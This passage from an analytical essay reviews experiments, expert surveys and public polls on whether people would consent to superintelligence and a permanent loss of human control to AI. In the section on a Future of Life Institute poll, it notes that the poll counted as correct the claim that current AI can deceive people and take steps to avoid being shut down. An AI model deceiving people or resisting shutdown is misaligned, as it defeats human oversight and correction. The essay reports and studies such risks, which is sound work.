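Researchers could offer participants an agent that performs equally well whether or not they can take the work back after any round, and measure how much extra payment they would require to give up that right. If the amount were small even when the agent's later performance was uncertain, people might not protect the right when it mattered. A large amount would suggest that they understand the danger of a handover they cannot reverse, even though they give up single decisions for little money. The stakes would still be small, but the experiment would measure how much people value being able to take back control.

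Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction. A person who lies for 60 cents through a machine might be too frightened or ashamed to do so when lives depended on it, or might be more tempted because there was more to gain. The differences between conditions are more likely than the exact percentages to hold outside the experiments. It would be surprising if vague instructions made cheating easier for small sums and harder for large ones, but there is no reason to expect an honesty rate of 15% outside a game with a dial.

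The hardest step in applying these experiments to superintelligent AI is generalizing from one person's choice to everyone's. In experiments with teams, those that agree easily place little or no value on keeping control of a decision, while those with internal conflicts value it very highly. Humanity is much more like the teams with conflicts. Members of a divided group may want control partly to stop other members from getting their way, and an impartial AI might do that just as well as a vote.

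A collective decision also applies to people with opposite preferences. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, more than half of the participants would pay to decide for themselves, and more than a quarter would pay to avoid it. As long as people keep control, those who would rather not decide can still let an AI make their personal decisions, but after a permanent handover, those who want to decide for themselves would have no way to regain control.

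## Surveys of experts and the public

In the experiments on delegation, people made minor choices for small sums. Surveys can include direct questions about humanity's future, although respondents have nothing at stake when they answer. The results show what researchers close to the technology expect and what members of the public say they would consent to. Neither result can establish whether superintelligence is worth its risks, because a majority can misjudge a danger and expertise in AI gives nobody special authority on the value of self-rule.

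### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In September 2026 it released its fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, using answers from December 2024. It asked them how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

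The median answer of 10% is a higher risk than Jones's planner would accept for wealth alone in most of the cases Jones considers, but it is far below Bostrom's limit of 97%. However, Jones and Bostrom set limits only on the risk of extinction, while the survey question also covers permanent disempowerment.

Many AI researchers who see a risk of catastrophe also expect large benefits. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

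A smaller survey from October 2026 shows the same mixture. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Of these, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These figures total more than 100%, so at least 12% of the researchers held both views.

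People who agree on the risk from AI can disagree about how fast to develop it. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 34% chose a slower one, and 29% chose the current pace. Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster might want to slow down to make AI safer, or might oppose a delay because they think it would put a less careful developer in the lead.

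The sample has two main weaknesses. First, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got replies from only about 10%. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 34%, not 51%. Even then, a third of the field would see a substantial chance of disaster. Second, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

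*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The survey's timelines might therefore have been shorter if more company researchers had responded, but these researchers also have a financial and professional stake in believing that their work will transform the world.

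Who is surveyed matters even more when respondents select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people arriving at a public event at Harvard University about the dangers of AI. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the median researcher in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

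Researchers can also take the possibility of extinction seriously but worry more about other risks. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended response. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The greater concern about false information may be reasonable, since it is already spreading and people can do something about it now.

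### How the public weighs benefits against control

Few polls cover superintelligence in any detail. The most detailed is the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence and released the results alongside a public statement calling for a ban. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", the poll's term for superintelligence, and were told that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated reasons for and against developing it.

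| Possible benefit | Good reason to develop | Possible harm | Good reason not to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving major scientific challenges | 67% | Human extinction | 66% |
| Abundance and an end to scarcity | 66% | AI that is impossible to control | 66% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | AI replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | Power concentrated in its creators | 65% |

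Respondents rated the loss of human decision-making almost as good a reason to refuse superintelligence as extinction. This is weak evidence that people value control for reasons beyond survival, because many people give similar answers to every item when they rate a long list of harms. The scale was also confusing, since it asked whether each harm was a good or bad "reason not to develop" the technology. As many as 23% called possible extinction a bad reason, and some of them may have misread the question.

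Bostrom's case for superintelligence depends on people living much longer, yet only 58% of respondents counted an end to disease, ageing and death in its favour, and 22% counted it against. When the poll asked about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled humans but not exceed them, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to build it. People may want cures without wanting to live for centuries. If so, a less capable AI would provide most of the medical benefit they care about.

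Asked for their overall position, 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute combines the first two groups into 64% who oppose the current course, but they disagree about whether superintelligence would be acceptable if people could keep control of it.

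Bostrom's reasoning implies that the old and the poor should want an early launch, but in this poll opponents of superhuman AI tended to be older than average and supporters younger. Households earning less than $50,000 a year ranked an immediate pause second among the policies they supported, while those earning more than $100,000 did not rank it in their top three. Bostrom was writing about what people have reason to want, so these results don't refute him. The poll also didn't give respondents an estimate of how many years of life they might gain, and people who doubt that the benefits would reach them have little reason to want an early launch.

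A poll that the firm Public First ran for Politico in September 2026 asked people whether AI developers should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or continue in order to gain significant benefits. In the United States, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that support across the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain ranged from 45% to 51% for pausing and from 31% to 40% for continuing. Public First interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, just after warnings from Anthropic employees and Amodei's call for slower progress had dominated the news, so support for a pause may have been unusually high.

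Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that most Americans would still want a person to take part in reading medical scans even if AI had been proven more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a sign of distrust. That is plausible, because respondents may not believe the proof they were told to assume. They may also want someone who can explain the result or take responsibility for it. Their answer does not show that they would reject the AI's help, because they would still get much of the benefit if a doctor read the scan alongside it.

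### Wording and familiarity

Small differences between questions can greatly change the results. The table compares four polls of Americans about AI and human extinction.

| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2025 | Concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
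| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned about a possible threat to human survival | 73% |

The YouGov figures come from the Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The last row is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table is weak evidence of a steady rise in fear, because no two polls used the same question, and the last two are ten points apart although both date from the same month. Answers to a repeated question are better evidence of a trend. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

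Answers to policy questions vary just as much. In the same month as the Politico poll, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 20 points higher than for a pause in the Politico poll. Excluding people without an opinion from both polls shrinks the gap to 12 points, with 73% for the bill and 61% for a pause. The remaining gap may be because the Politico question mentioned significant benefits, or because Politico polled all adults rather than likely voters.

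Support for a ban also falls when people can choose something milder. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The polls suggest that most people want more caution, but it is much less clear how many would give up superintelligence permanently.

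Some respondents endorse policies that contradict each other. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 52% of people who work on AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Researchers also give inconsistent answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause a disaster, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely a disaster was to result from people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, although a disaster of this kind cannot be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind.

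The Future of Life Institute tested respondents' knowledge of AI by asking what current systems can do. Among high scorers, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. People who already feared AI were more likely to get these right, so the score partly measures worry about AI as well as knowledge of it. Self-described experts were unusually open to unrestricted development.

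### Extinction and replacement

Survey experiments can show the reasons for people's answers about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and extinction. Participants who chose the second considered extinction uniquely bad, because losing the last 20% of humanity mattered more to them than losing the first 80%.

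The researchers randomly assigned American participants to different versions of the question.

| Version | Roughly how many considered extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile but kills nobody | 47% |
| People die, and participants are reminded of the long-term consequences | 50% |
| People die, but if humanity survives it will have an extremely good future | 77% |

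In the basic version, most people's judgments matched a person-affecting view. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so it is four times as bad if only the living count. But a simple reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who disagreed. Many people seem to have overlooked the value of future generations rather than rejected it. A poll that asks about extinction without mentioning the future may therefore miss a concern that people would have on reflection.

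The promised future had the largest effect. This complicates the case for superintelligence, because the better the future its supporters promise, the worse people will think it is to risk extinction to reach it. In the experiment, however, humanity reached that future simply by surviving. Someone who thought only superintelligence could bring it about would think that refusing to build it also meant losing that future.

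None of these versions included artificial successors. An experimenter could test successionism directly by adding an outcome in which everyone dies but happy artificial minds carry on, and seeing whether people still considered extinction uniquely bad. The nearest evidence is about whether people want such minds to exist. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that 69% of Americans in 2023 supported a ban on sentient AI, while 38% supported legal rights for sentient AIs. This suggests that most people would oppose creating the successors Shiller hopes for, though they might support a ban either to protect humanity or to spare machines from suffering.

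### Whether people disagree about facts or values

Polls seldom record why people hold their views. *Why They Disagree* examines the arguments guests made on AI researcher Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. Language models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimists' premises with pessimists' to find where they conflicted. This produced 7,526 pairs of opposing arguments on existential risk.

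| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

A root disagreement is one that would remain even if the speakers resolved all their other disagreements. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether well-behaved AIs could make a serious failure recoverable. Evidence could settle much of their dispute. The paper also cites a separate project in which opposing experts worked together for months and likewise found that they differed about causes and forecasts, although they hardly moved closer to agreement.

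The guests on one podcast are not a random sample of experts, and people often leave their values unstated. The analysis used models to infer unstated premises, and two human reviewers found no invented content in 200 of the arguments. A more important limit is that the debate was about whether AI will cause extinction, a factual question about an outcome that hardly anyone on either side wants. Whether a good life under AI rule would be worth the loss of human control depends much more on values. The same analysis found a larger share of conflict over values, about a third of the total, in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagree about what counts as a real relationship. That debate was too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but disputes about handing control to AI may well resemble it more closely than they resemble the extinction debate.

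According to Portfolio, the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts may be right about what AI will do, but a member of the public who accepted all their forecasts could still refuse to give up control. This limits how far expert opinion can answer the question of consent.

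### People who were not asked

None of these surveys comes close to measuring the worldwide consent that Häggström asks for. The Politico poll is the broadest, but it covers only six rich countries with about 8% of the world's people. A poll of Americans cannot show whether people in poor countries would accept more risk, as Jones's model predicts, or be more suspicious of a technology that a few American and Chinese companies control.

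A permanent loss of control would also bind people not yet born, whom pollsters cannot interview and whose interests today's respondents may not share. A poll gives equal weight to an 80-year-old who hopes for a cure and a 20-year-old who expects to have grandchildren, although the younger one would live with the result much longer. Polls could still help by asking whether people would accept a handover that later generations could reverse, and whether they would accept a permanent one.
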